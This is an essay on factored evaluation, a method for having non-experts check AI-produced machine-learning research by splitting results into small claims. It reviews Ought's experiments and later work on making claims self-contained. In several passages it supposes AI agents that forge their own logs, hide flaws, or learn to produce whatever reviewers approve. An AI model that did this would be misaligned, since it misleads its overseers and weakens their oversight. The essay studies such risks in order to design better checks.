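# Splitting AI research results into small claims that non-experts can check

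## The proposal and the inference it depends on

Factored evaluation is a way to check expert work without another expert. Someone splits the work into small claims, and each claim goes to a reviewer who sees little or nothing beyond that claim and the evidence for it. If every claim passes, the work passes. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Researchers in that field expected that people would one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Machine-learning research is now an obvious place to try the method, because AI systems do much of the work and the people who approve the results do not always have the time or skill to judge them as a whole.

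### How much of the research AI does

The laboratories publish figures on this, but each measures something slightly different. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. That figure covers only code that reaches production. The company's leaders have estimated that the share is 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. Anthropic concedes that lines of code overstate productivity. They are still a fair measure of the reviewing load, because somebody has to approve them.

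OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the AI agents in the company's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time than the humans worked. The company also reported that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and they still decide which results to pursue.

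A third figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which uses a scale from 0 to 5 that the research group Epoch AI devised to rate how far AI automates each task in AI research. By August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, and more than 90% of the work was rated "AI collaborates" or higher. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects course and approves the output. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that this definition does not require the person to understand anything. The Chinese technology site IT之家 adds in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that the share was under 1% in February, that Claude worked fully autonomously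 on none of the measured tasks, and that Claude models rated a sample of about 15,000 tasks to produce these figures. The 26% is therefore probably best read as a rough number, though there is little doubt that the share rose.

Some of this work now consists of whole research projects. In April 2026 Anthropic published one in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Each method was scored by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, although people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result did not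 transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Somebody at the laboratory has to decide how far to believe a figure like 97%. They would normally start by questioning whoever ran the experiments, but here AI agents ran them.

A reviewer may lack the time to check AI research, the skill to check it, or both. Anthropic says that human code review has already become a bottleneck. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". These people could understand the work if they took the time to read it, and Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before its difficulty does. An outside auditor or a regulator may also lack the skill. In either case, a flaw that is approved by mistake and gets into a trained model may be hard to detect, and removing it may take another training run.

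Laboratories have so far responded largely with more AI. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed code changes before they merge. Anthropic found that such a review would have stopped about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its claude.ai site. That is useful, but people must still trust a model's overall verdict, now the second model's instead of the first's. Bodkin and colleagues would have the responsible people explain their work to independent auditors, because they hold that approval without comprehension is meaningless. Factored evaluation relies on the opposite assumption, that the participants' combined approval can be meaningful even though none of them needs to understand the whole result.

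### Factored cognition, and the turn from producing to judging

Factored evaluation is a special case of factored cognition, which means doing complex thinking by splitting it into small tasks, each done by someone who sees little of the whole. The term is associated with Ought, a non-profit research organisation that ran experiments on the idea with human participants. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces it with a thought experiment. A person has fifteen minutes at a computer to answer a question, and can hand out up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. The copies are no cleverer and also have fifteen minutes each, but they run so fast that their answers come back at once. With this help, the person can answer questions they couldn't answer alone. If every copy can also use 100 copies, there are 10,000 at the second level and a million at the third, though nobody thinks for more than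 fifteen minutes. Ought wanted to know which tasks such a structure could do, and which, if any, it could not do however large it grew.

The motive was partly practical. Machine-learning systems can learn from records of people doing small, explicit tasks, so if people could do difficult thinking in small pieces, a model could learn the pieces and a program could combine them. This idea is central to iterated distillation and amplification, an approach to alignment from the researcher Paul Christiano.

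People can use small tasks to produce an answer or to judge one. Ought illustrates this with the question "What are all of the nouns in the sentence below?" In factored generation, a participant has to list the nouns, and may split that task into easier ones and delegate them. In factored evaluation, someone else has already supplied the answers, and the participant picks the better one, such as "dog" or "cat". Participants now break down the task of judging the answers.

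Ought began with generation and switched to evaluation in March 2019. Ought gave four reasons:

- If experts, or models trained end to end, can already produce good answers, there is no need to rebuild their ability out of small pieces.
- Checking is often easier than doing. A finished Sudoku takes far less work to verify than to solve.
- Factored generation needed extremely large trees of tasks for any problem of interesting complexity. (In earlier trials, reading-comprehension questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when Ought split them up.)
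- A method that tells better answers from worse ones can supply the reward signal for training a model, whereas examples of good work only show what good work looks like.

For AI-run research, the first reason is almost enough on its own, because the agents already produce results and people lack a way to judge them. The second reason is less certain to apply, because a research result is much harder to check than a Sudoku solution.

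The terms used here for splitting up work and judging the pieces come mostly from a later experiment by Ought (2020), in which participants assessed short arguments about film reviews. The root claim is the overall result that a reviewer must accept or reject, such as Ought's example that a certain film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. Subclaims support the root claim, and evidence supports the subclaims. In Ought's experiment, the evidence was quotations from the review. Together, the root claim, subclaims and evidence form a claim tree. A step is one claim in the tree together with what the author offers directly in its support. The judge is the person or model who decides whether a step holds, and a local check is a judgment of one step made without seeing the rest of the tree.

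Such a tree has two kinds of step. At the bottom, a judge sees a subclaim and its evidence, and estimates how likely the subclaim is to be true. At the top, a different judge sees the root claim and the subclaims, and estimates how likely the root claim is to be true if all the subclaims are. Ought combined the verdicts by a weakest-link rule, under which a root claim passes only if every step passes. Ought contrasts this approach with debate, a related proposal in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and the judge usually reads the entire exchange before naming a winner.

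The procedure can go wrong in two ways. Judges can accept a flawed step or result (a false pass) or reject a sound one (a false alarm). Ought cared most about avoiding false passes, even if that meant rejecting many true claims. That seems the right priority for AI research too, at least where a result will feed into the next model or a decision about safety. A false alarm in those cases usually means that someone has to check the work again.

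Ought's experiments with film reviews gave mixed results even on arguments this short. Ought ultimately wanted judges with no knowledge of a field to be able to spot-check complex arguments by experts in that field. Machine-learning research is a fair test of that goal.

### An experiment to check

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program does well on a collection of examples, the training data. A model can do well on those examples by memorising them, so researchers hold back other examples, the test data, and score the finished model on these. The metric is the rule that turns performance into a number. Accuracy, the simplest metric, is the share of test examples the model gets right. A baseline is a simpler or older method that researchers score on the same task, so that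 readers can see what the new method adds. Most experiments involve chance, for instance in the order of the training examples or the starting values of the weights. The random seed is a number that fixes these choices. A different seed gives a slightly different score, so researchers often run an experiment with several seeds and report the mean.

The following example is invented. An AI agent has been working on ways to tell when a language model is being deceptive. While a language model writes an answer, it computes long lists of numbers internally, and a probe is a small classifier that reads such a list and attaches a label to it. In its simplest form a probe has one weight for each number in the list. If the list is h₁ to hₙ and the weights are w₁ to wₙ, the probe labels the answer "deceptive" whenever

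w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ > t

where t is some threshold, and "honest" otherwise. Training the probe means finding weights and a threshold that sort the training examples well. The attraction is that internal activity might give away a lie that the wording of the answer conceals.

The agent reports, as its root claim, that its probe detects deceptive answers with 96% accuracy, against 88% for a baseline. It offers six claims in support:

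1. The dataset contains 4,000 labelled answers.
2. The agent split them at random, 80% to one part and 20% to the other.
3. It trained the probe only on the larger part.
4. It measured accuracy on the remaining part.
5. The baseline scored 88%.
6. The scores are means over five random seeds.

The larger part therefore holds 3,200 answers and the smaller one 800. On average over the seeds, the probe labelled 768 of the 800 correctly and the baseline 704, a difference of 64 answers.

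With evidence attached, this becomes a claim tree of the same shape as Ought's. The first claim comes with the data file, the second with the few lines of code that do the splitting, the third with the training script, the fourth with the scoring script, the fifth with the baseline's log, and the sixth with a table of scores, one row for each seed. Judges check six steps that each link a claim to its evidence and a seventh that links the six claims to the root. The judge of the third claim might see only that claim and the training script, and be asked whether the script reads any answer from outside the larger part. That judge doesn't need to know what a probe is for or that deception is involved. Only the judge of the top step sees all six claims together, and that judge doesn't see their evidence.

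In Ought's reading experiments, nobody could lie about the quotations, so the judges had some evidence they could rely on. Files and logs would have to be equally reliable here. An agent that could write its own logs could support almost any claim, so a fair version of the procedure needs records that the agent cannot alter, or a separate rerun of the code.

### Five premises

Suppose all seven steps pass. A reviewer who concludes that the result is sound, and acts on it, relies on five premises:

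1. A non-expert can judge each step correctly from what the local check shows.
2. Reviewers can keep judges' mistakes from accumulating, and can locate a flaw without checking every step.
3. Steps that hold singly also hold together.
4. The claims cover everything that could undermine the result.
5. The root claim answers the question that matters.

The Sudoku meets these conditions with almost no extra work. Each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes in a completed grid must contain the digits 1 to 9 once, which makes 27 local checks. Anyone who knows the digits can do one of these checks with the rest of the grid covered up, and can easily repeat it if the result is in doubt. Someone must also confirm that the solver left the printed digits alone, because a grid can pass all 27 checks and still be the solution to a different puzzle. This twenty-eighth check is easy to forget, but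 no others are needed, because a grid that passes all 28 is correct by definition.

Research has no rule book that lists the checks, so each premise needs its own argument. The first premise concerns the judges. They can confirm that a file has 4,000 rows by doing little more than counting, but they have to follow code to confirm what a training script reads, and some claims in machine learning may depend on knowledge that no short explanation can supply. Even capable judges make mistakes, and under the weakest-link rule every additional step is another chance to wrongly reject a sound result, while a lenient judge who receives the one bad step in a flawed result lets the whole result through. A real project would also have far more than seven steps, and if reviewers can open only some of them, they need a way to find the faulty one.

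One premise is that the steps in the tree hold together. Suppose one script records response times in seconds and another reads the same file as milliseconds. Each script matches its description, so two judges who each see only one description will correctly pass both scripts. This is an interaction flaw, an error in how steps combine even though each step is correct on its own. The judge of the top step might notice it if the subclaims happen to mention units.

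A report can also mislead without any such clash. A framing flaw is an error in what someone asked, measured, compared, left out or concluded, even though every reported claim is true. For example, a drug trial might report its figures accurately but never mention the patients who dropped out. This omission breaks the premise that the claims cover everything relevant, and local checks are unlikely to find it because a judge can only examine claims that somebody has written down. The last premise fails when a correct and complete report answers a slightly different question from the reader's. The root claim in the invented example is about accuracy on 800 answers, but a safety team reading it probably wants to decide whether to rely on the probe to monitor a model in use. The team needs some reason to think that accuracy on those answers is enough to decide this.

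Better judges, more judges, and more time for each would help with the first two premises but do much less for the other three. Even if seven perfect judges examined the seven steps, a flawed result would pass if it had an interaction flaw or a framing flaw outside what any of them saw. How much factored evaluation can offer therefore depends a good deal on where the subtle flaws in machine-learning research lie. If most are inside single steps, such as a wrong line in a script or a number that does not match its log, small checks by ordinary people could catch a large share of them, and the remaining difficulties are cost and training. But a reviewer may learn little from a tree full of passed checks if most of the flaws lie between steps or in the framing.

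## What Ought's experiments with human judges found

Between 2018 and the end of 2019, Ought tested parts of this idea in three experiments. In the first, volunteers wrote programs in short turns. In the second, judges questioned two experts about a text the judges could not read. In the third, judges checked the steps of written arguments one at a time. Only the third used claim trees and local checks. The earlier two show how Ought arrived at that design, and critics have relied heavily on the programming experiment.

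### Programming in ten-minute turns

From September to November 2018, Ben Goldhaber, with help from the researcher Owain Evans and the Ought team, had people solve programming puzzles in relay. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that require some insight and a working program. An easy one asks how many ways there are to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player worked on the puzzle for ten minutes, leaving notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. Then a new player, who had not seen the puzzle or any of the earlier work, took over for ten minutes. This continued until someone found the right answer, which the website could confirm automatically.

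One of these players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for such a puzzle, and the organisers expected the relay to be much slower. The 103 volunteer programmers started 40 puzzles and solved four, but they spent only 48 hours in total, over 288 turns, or about seven turns (72 minutes) per puzzle. Only 25 of the puzzles had more than five players, so in many cases players stopped coming. One puzzle counted as unsolved had an answer that was off by 0.00000001.

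The failure of the longest chain, which had 41 players, is harder to excuse. They worked on a puzzle about numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9. Their program kept a row of yes/no flags to record which digits a number contained, and one line wrongly set the flag for the number's first digit to "no". The players otherwise made a lot of progress, but the bug remained at the end, after almost seven hours of combined work. Goldhaber and Evans thought ten minutes was too little time to find it in a program of that size.

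Nobody in the chain had the job of checking the one faulty line, so this failure is weaker evidence against small checks than it first seems. Each player received the whole program, had to work out what it did, and then had to decide what to do next. One player later recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the full ten minutes reading. The same player made the most progress when someone earlier had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which didn't require understanding the whole puzzle. A judge who saw only the faulty line and the claim that it marks the first digit as present might well have caught the mistake in a minute, but someone would first have had to think of writing that claim.

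The relay therefore tested something rather different from factored evaluation. Its players produced work in sequence, each inheriting the confusion and mistakes of everyone before them, whereas judges in factored evaluation work independently on something already finished. The write-up says that a relay of inexperienced players is "probably" less efficient than working alone, but that nobody had rigorously compared the two. When asked later what the experiment meant for the wider question, Goldhaber answered that there was not much to conclude, because the puzzles, the mix of players or the software could each have been to blame.

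### A judge who can read 650 characters

Ought's other early experiments split tasks into trees instead of chains. Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's chief executive, said they were small-scale and that the participants already knew the research background. The experiments still tested factored generation, and the trees became enormous.

Ought turned to evaluation partly because it was trying to shrink those trees. According to Ought, an expert could summarise a whole branch, so that participants need to expand only the hardest branches. An adversary could choose those branches, and would win by finding a place where the splitting fails. This is nearly the same as evaluation, since an expert supplies answers and an opponent looks for faults in them.

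The new experiments needed a judge who knew less than the experts, so Ought gave the experts a text and kept it from the judge. Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* gives the example of Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of wood pulp and ice. Two experts read the Wikipedia article about it. One answered that the plan could have worked and the other that it couldn't, and the judge, who had never heard of the project, had to decide which answer was right.

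In the version that Ought reported on in October 2019, the text was an album review from the music magazine Pitchfork, and the question was what the reviewer thought of the album. The game went like this:

1. Two experts read the whole review, and each proposed an answer. One was honest. The other was malicious, and tried to get a wrong but plausible answer accepted.
2. The judge could read at most 650 characters, roughly a hundred words, and so could never read the review.
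3. The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing. Both experts answered each one.
4. Since one of those answers might be a lie, every question opened a new game, in which a different judge decided which of the two answers to that question was the honest one. That judge could ask questions too.
5. A branch ended when some judge chose an answer without asking anything.

Only the quotations and their positions in the text were beyond dispute.

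The method could succeed only if the honest answer won consistently, however clever the malicious expert was. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised the game in the Alignment Newsletter, pointed out that this must hold for every possible malicious strategy, and that human players may never find the best ones. Ought tried to make up for this by giving the malicious expert advantages that the honest one lacked.

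The honest answer did not win consistently enough. Although more than 60 participants were by then spending a combined total of over 150 hours a week on these experiments, Ought reported that it had not shown factored evaluation to work reliably on reading comprehension.

One problem was that the judges did not know what to ask. Ought had hoped that good strategies would emerge as people played to win, but the players mostly found tricks that suited music reviews and the rules of this game. Ought's staff also found it hard, and concluded that a few people would have to work on strategies full time, preferably people with a background in probability and logic. This is slightly awkward for a method meant to save expertise, because whoever decides how to split the question needs some of the expertise that the judges no longer need.

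The players and staff did suggest some approaches. A judge could split each answer into separate claims and have the experts give evidence for each. The judge could also ask the experts how to choose between their answers, and then follow that procedure. Or each expert could write out a complete argument in a standard format at the start, for the judge to check. Ought thought none of these was sufficient on its own, though the written-out argument looks very much like the claim trees Ought tested next.

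Another problem was that even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or picked the wrong answer by accident, so the malicious expert could win without fooling anyone. Ought's remedy was ensembling, or giving the same small task to several people and combining their answers, for instance by a vote.

The trees were still too large after the move to evaluation. In an extreme case, 22 people worked on a game for more than two months, through 42 subquestions and 195 assignments, without answering the original question. If every judge used all six questions, a tree three levels deep would contain 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 smaller games.

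Ought dealt with this through a rule called Most Interesting Branch. The two experts agreed to explore a single path down the tree and defer to each other's answers everywhere else, so three levels took three smaller games instead of 258. The outcome then depends heavily on the choice of path. If the honest expert steers the game towards a branch where the opponent happens to be right, the only check is used without exposing the lie. With an album review, the honest expert has read everything and can usually tell where the lie is. The rule gives much less protection against an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument with a faulty step that none of the participants can locate.

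### Checking film reviews one step at a time

In its next experiment, published in January 2020, Ought replaced the live questioning with very short arguments fixed in advance, and each judge saw one step.

An expert, in practice an Ought employee, read a film review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a root claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false, and this verdict counted as the correct answer. The same expert then built the claim tree, choosing subclaims and quotations that supported the root claim whether or not it was true. Another expert read the review and added rebuttals to undermine particular steps, for example by showing that a quotation was out of context. The rebuttals also had to be quotations, so the second expert could not write "this does not follow", which caused problems later.

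Every root claim came in three versions. At depth 0, the judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with up to 200 characters of supporting quotations and 200 characters of rebuttal. At depth 2, the expert put subclaims between the root claim and the quotations so that different people could judge different steps. Depth 0 tested whether people could guess the answers from general knowledge, and they could not. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they got 20 of 51 right.

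Ought analysed 49 trees, 24 with true root claims and 25 with false ones, for which at least four people had judged every step. People made 2,722 judgments, with 826 at depth 0, 344 at depth 1 and 1,552 at depth 2. The depth-2 trees had 207 steps in total, or about four per tree, and each step received seven or eight judgments on average.

Each judgment was a percentage. To turn a pile of percentages into a verdict, Ought had to make two choices. One was the percentile, which fixes how much weight the more doubtful judges get. If four judges say 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, and the median is 25%. The other was the threshold that a step has to clear. Under the weakest-link rule, a tree passes only if

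min over all steps s of P(s) > t

where P(s) is the chosen percentile of the judgments on step s, and t is the threshold. The rule is blind to small doubts that pile up. If every step in a five-step tree scores 80%, the tree clears any threshold below 80%, yet if those were accurate and independent probabilities, the chance that all five steps hold would be only 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

Ought then looked for the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%. Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true, and recall is the share of true claims that get accepted. The search gave these results:

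| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile used | 72nd | 30th | 1st |
| Threshold | 59% | 69% | 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| True claims rejected (false alarms) | 23 | 16 | 14 |
| False claims accepted (false passes) | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |
| Precision | 100% | 82% | 91% |
| Recall | 8% | 36% | 42% |

(The columns for depths 0 and 1 cover 51 trees, the column for depth 2 only 49.)

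A laboratory might accept one false pass in 25 even if it meant rejecting more than half of the sound results. But Ought picked the settings separately for each depth after seeing the answers, and a reviewer of new research has no answers to tune on. Tuning alone probably does not explain the other results, because in the depth-0 column the same search had no evidence to work on and found only two true claims it could safely accept. Still, the results vary greatly with the settings. At depth 2, with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50% (values one might choose in advance), precision fell to 60% with a recall of 50%. With the median and a threshold of 75%, precision was again 60% and recall only 25%. Ought found few settings that gave both high precision and high accuracy.

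The best depth-2 setting used the 1st percentile of seven or eight judgments, which is very nearly the lowest of them. An average tree received about 32 judgments over all its steps and passed only if practically none of them fell below 23%, so any one judge could in effect reject it.

The veto helped because the judges were inclined to believe what they read. On most steps their average estimate was above 50%, even for claims that the expert had written to be false. They also disagreed widely about the same step. Ought had expected ensembling to smooth out occasional mistakes, but the judgments varied far more than that. Some true claims got high estimates from nearly everyone, but the judges never agreed as closely that a false claim was unlikely. If each step is scored by the 25th percentile of its judgments, nine of the 25 false trees had a step below 25%, compared with one of the true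 trees.

Perhaps the most damaging result for the method is that depth 2 added little to depth 1. The two columns differ by about one tree in each direction, and Ought accepted that its data do not show a significant difference. Yet the argument is only split into subclaims at depth 2. At depth 1, a single judge sees the root claim and some quotations, and nothing has been broken down beyond the choice of quotations. The comparison even slightly favoured depth 2, because the judges of its top step could read up to 400 characters of subclaims in addition to the 200 characters of rebuttal. The experiment is decent evidence that people can learn something about a claim from a few selected quotations, but hardly any evidence that splitting the argument further helps them.

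### How false claims got through

To understand the errors, Ought went through the trees by hand, calling a tree valid if the 25th percentile on every step exceeded 50%. It counted nine false passes and twelve false alarms. (The precision it published for the same settings implies eight false passes, a discrepancy it did not explain.)

One false pass concerned a film that China had banned. The root claim, slightly simplified, was that the reviewer was glad to see the film's political statement distributed around the world despite the ban. It had four subclaims:

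- The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about Chinese history.
- The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism.
- The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

None of the four subclaims gives the reason the reviewer was pleased that the film was spreading. A quick reader could still take them as proof of the root claim, because the film is political and the reviewer dwells on its politics. The reviewer was glad that people would see the film's artistic treatment of history, and the political statement had nothing to do with it. The judges of the top step missed this gap, although they could have noticed it from the root claim and the four subclaims in front of them. The second expert could not point it out, because the review had no line such as "my excitement is not about the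 politics" to quote.

In eight of the nine false passes, the judges didn't notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. In eight of the nine, the individual steps were too complex. Seven trees had both problems. Less often, the evidence was ambiguous or figurative (three trees) or the rebuttals were badly chosen (two). In three trees the root claim may not have been clearly false, so perhaps the experts, rather than the judges, made a few of these errors.

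A better judge could have caught the gap in the China argument. That is not true of another false pass, in which the root claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The quotations described the characters as rich kids angry at their parents, and as "slumming brats". From those words a judge could reasonably infer that they were teenagers. They were in fact immature adults, as other remarks in the review made clear, for instance that one of them had graduated from college. If S is the claim, q the quotation and t the full text, Ought put the situation this way:

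P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

The judge reasoned correctly from q and still reached the wrong answer. The remarks that would have corrected it were scattered over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and the second expert had only 200 characters to convey them. Ought proposed, but had not tried, letting rebuttals be claims in the critic's own words, with their own evidence. That would probably have fixed both examples, since "one of the activists has a college degree" is a short sentence.

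Nearly all of these nine trees involved something missing, which seems to favour the pessimistic answer about where subtle flaws lie. But they are limited evidence, because the experiment's rules required genuine quotations, so an expert who had to argue for a falsehood could hardly do it except by leaving things out. An AI agent that writes up its own experiments can be wrong in more ways, and many of those, such as misreporting a number, are easier to catch.

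The judges raised false alarms on twelve claims, half of all the true ones. In eight of these, a mistake by the person who built the tree, such as an overly specific subclaim, contributed substantially, so honest work can fail these checks because someone split it up badly. In six, the evidence was ambiguous or too indirect for a small tree. For example, Ebert might spend a paragraph on the indignities a film's heroine suffers before she snaps, and the paragraph would make clear that the film was good, although no single sentence did.

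### Wentworth's criticism

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth published a deliberately one-sided argument against the idea that people can split up hard thinking, and warned readers that his considered opinion was more favourable. He argued that large organisations are often incompetent, even though most people in them are decent and trying to help, because coordination is scarce and it is hard to divide a job into pieces that fit together again. Giving each person less time and adding more people makes this worse. Wentworth granted that assembly lines and competitive markets divide some problems very well. But an alignment method would have to divide every problem it was used on, and a single problem that people cannot divide might be enough to make it fail.

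Wentworth's experimental evidence was the relay. A participant had told him that the shared notes were mostly useless and that people kept repeating each other's work, until somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle in one turn. He thought the turns were five minutes long but was not sure, and the published write-up gives ten. It also describes players solving a puzzle called Prize Strings by building quickly on one another's work.

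Wei Dai, a computer scientist, replied that real organisations are a poor guide because their members want different things. Economists' models of why firms exist and where they waste effort nearly always assume such differences, and most of the waste disappears without that assumption. The proposals Wentworth attacked would use many copies of one worker with one goal, and labour would be almost free. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about twenty people who did share a goal, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. Wei Dai was also sceptical of the proposals, and objected mainly to Wentworth's confidence. Wei Dai's reply only partly applies to checking AI research, because the judges may well share a goal, but the agent whose work they are judging may have learned to produce whatever gets approved.

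Shah, who had summarised Ought's game, predicted before anyone played that the relay would fail. He expected one of the harder puzzles to take more than fifty times as long as it would take him alone, and thought the players would probably never solve it. But he was fairly hopeful about large groups of AI agents, partly because a designer can work out an elaborate procedure once and give it to every copy, whereas each new human employee has to learn it. Both Shah and a hostile observer expected the relay to fail, so its failure is only weak evidence about which of them is right.

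Another reply is that Wentworth's examples are nearly all about producing something, while the task here is to check it. People building a product together need to know enough about each other's work to decide what to do next, but a judge doesn't need that knowledge to say whether a script reads one file or two. Another participant in the discussion added that checking can be very inefficient as long as it is possible, and that a capable AI could search through a huge number of ways to present an argument for one where people can judge each step in a single sitting. Human colleagues have never had that kind of help. This reply seems right as far as it goes, and it means the relay doesn't count as evidence here. But it is only limited reassurance, because Ought's trees also grew unmanageable when the task was evaluation.

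This reply does not address another of Wentworth's examples, in which a business owner who knows no law needs a contract from a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants it to achieve. Wentworth expects their contract to be worse than one written by an owner with legal training. He says he has seen the same problem with product designers and engineers, though he offers experience rather than data. Still, the owner is a reviewer who has to accept or reject finished expert work. Even if the lawyer explains every clause truthfully and the owner understands every explanation, the contract can still lack a clause that the owner would have insisted on had anyone mentioned it.

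### After the experiments

*Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) presented the film-review results to the alignment community as a partial success that was still "brittle". Wei Dai later commented there that the results "do not seem very conclusive" and asked what had happened to the further experiments Ought had talked about. Ought had ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 (Ought, 2020) and was by then building Elicit, a program to help people make forecasts, which later became a research assistant based on language models.

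In Ought's *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in August 2022, its staff recalled that choosing the right task had felt about as hard as choosing the right mechanism. When an experiment failed, they could not tell whether the mechanism was at fault or the task was too hard. The findings depended heavily on assumptions about the task, and Ought doubted that they would hold up in real use.

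The same difficulty is worse for anyone who wants to apply these results to machine-learning research. The film judges could not see the review but would have understood it, whereas someone checking a training script can have the entire file and still not know what it does. Ought's staff also used single-page texts, picked root claims that were clearly true or false and suited a two-level tree, and wrote the misleading arguments themselves. A research project offers far more places to hide a flaw, and an AI system trained on reviewers' approval might be much better than Ought's staff at hiding it.

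Precision also depends on the proportion of claims that are false, which was half for the root claims in this experiment. Suppose the depth-2 rates held exactly, so that 42% of true claims and 4% of false ones pass. If 900 of 1,000 claims are false, 42 true claims and 36 false ones pass, so nearly half of the claims that pass are wrong. If only 100 are false, 378 true claims and 4 false ones pass. Nobody knows the proportion for AI-run research, and it presumably varies a lot between kinds of results.

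Other differences favour research. Much of the film judges' disagreement was over tone and implication, and more care would not have removed it entirely. In research, a judge can often rerun code or compare a reported score with the log it came from, and two people who do this properly should get the same answer. Ought suspected that its task had been too unclear, and suggested starting again with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic.

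## Which research claims a non-expert can judge alone

A non-expert can misjudge a single claim from a research report even if everyone involved is honest. The claim may mean something different out of context, or the non-expert may understand it but lack the skill to compare it with the evidence. Carefully rewriting the claim prevents many misunderstandings, although it sometimes creates new ones. Rewriting doesn't make up for a lack of skill, and skill matters far more for some claims than for others.

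### Making a claim stand alone

A claim is self-contained if a judge who sees only that claim takes it to mean what a reader of the whole report would. *Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki and colleagues, 2021) defines this for single sentences. A rewritten sentence is valid if a reader can interpret it without context and it is true in exactly the same circumstances as the original sentence in context. The paper's example is a sentence about Croatia's football team, "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final". To make it stand alone, a writer has to name the team and say that the final was the World Cup's.

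The definition deliberately leaves out what a sentence implies. Suppose a report raises the question of whether the probe works on other language models, and answers that it works well on the model that supplied its training data. In that context, the answer strongly suggests that the probe fails on other models. The same answer sounds like good news when read alone, but the definition still counts it as a valid rewrite.

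Choi and colleagues had people rewrite Wikipedia sentences so that each could be understood on its own. About 30% of the sentences already could be, over 60% could be after small edits, and roughly 10% could not be made to stand alone. But they had chosen sentences that simple edits would usually fix, and they found articles on medicine and mathematics harder because a reader needs background knowledge or earlier paragraphs.

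For *SciClaimEval*, Ho, Wu and colleagues (2026) paired sentences from 180 papers in machine learning, language processing and medicine with the table or figure that each sentence mentions. Annotators could understand the claim without other text from the paper in 67% of the 1,664 pairs, needed the preceding sentences in 20%, and needed the full paper in 13%. A layperson would presumably need more help, since these annotators were graduate students and researchers. Sentences that point to a specific table or figure are also among the easiest research claims to isolate.

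The fifth claim in the invented probe example, "The baseline scored 88%", leaves out which baseline, data and metric were used. A fuller version might be: "A classifier that reads only the wording of the answers, trained on the same 3,200 answers as the probe, labelled 88% of the other 800 correctly, averaged over five seeds." The judge can understand this version but has about five things to check instead of one. If the log contains only one seed, the judge has to reject the claim even though the 88% may be right.

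*Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) describes how a claim can include too little context or too much. Suppose a chatbot's biography of the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson credits her with a medal at the European Athletics Championships. A judge who sees only the name and the medal may accept the claim because of a document about a different Ann Jansson. Adding the footballer's birth date and club would prevent the mix-up, but a document that confirms the main point without mentioning those details would then no longer support the claim.

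Gunjal and Durrett tested how often adding context to a claim makes it fail a check it would otherwise pass. They had a model add context to short claims, then write evidence that supported each original claim but omitted one of the added details. The extra detail turned a pass into a failure for 13% of all claims when the rewriting instructions were loose and 4% when they were stricter. After inspecting these failures by hand, they blamed unnecessary additions for 72.5% of them under the loose instructions and 43.8% under the stricter ones, or about 10% and 2% of all claims. The evidence was designed to expose the problem, so ordinary evidence would probably expose it less often.

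Readers also can't easily tell from a claim alone whether it has enough context. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) give the example "John Smith supports government regulations", which comes from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. The claim looks complete, but a fact-checker who finds that Smith opposes regulating healthcare may reject it. They therefore count context as missing only if adding it would change the verdict. They ran four extraction methods on answers from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, had a model write the fullest version of each claim, and searched for evidence on the original and full versions separately.

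The verdicts on the short and full versions of a claim differed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the method and the search engine. For 6.5% to 8.2% of claims, the short version passed and the full one failed, which is how a false pass arises. Some of these differences are probably noise, since two searches for the same claim can return different pages. But a reviewer with a hundred such claims can expect several verdicts to depend on how much context each claim includes.

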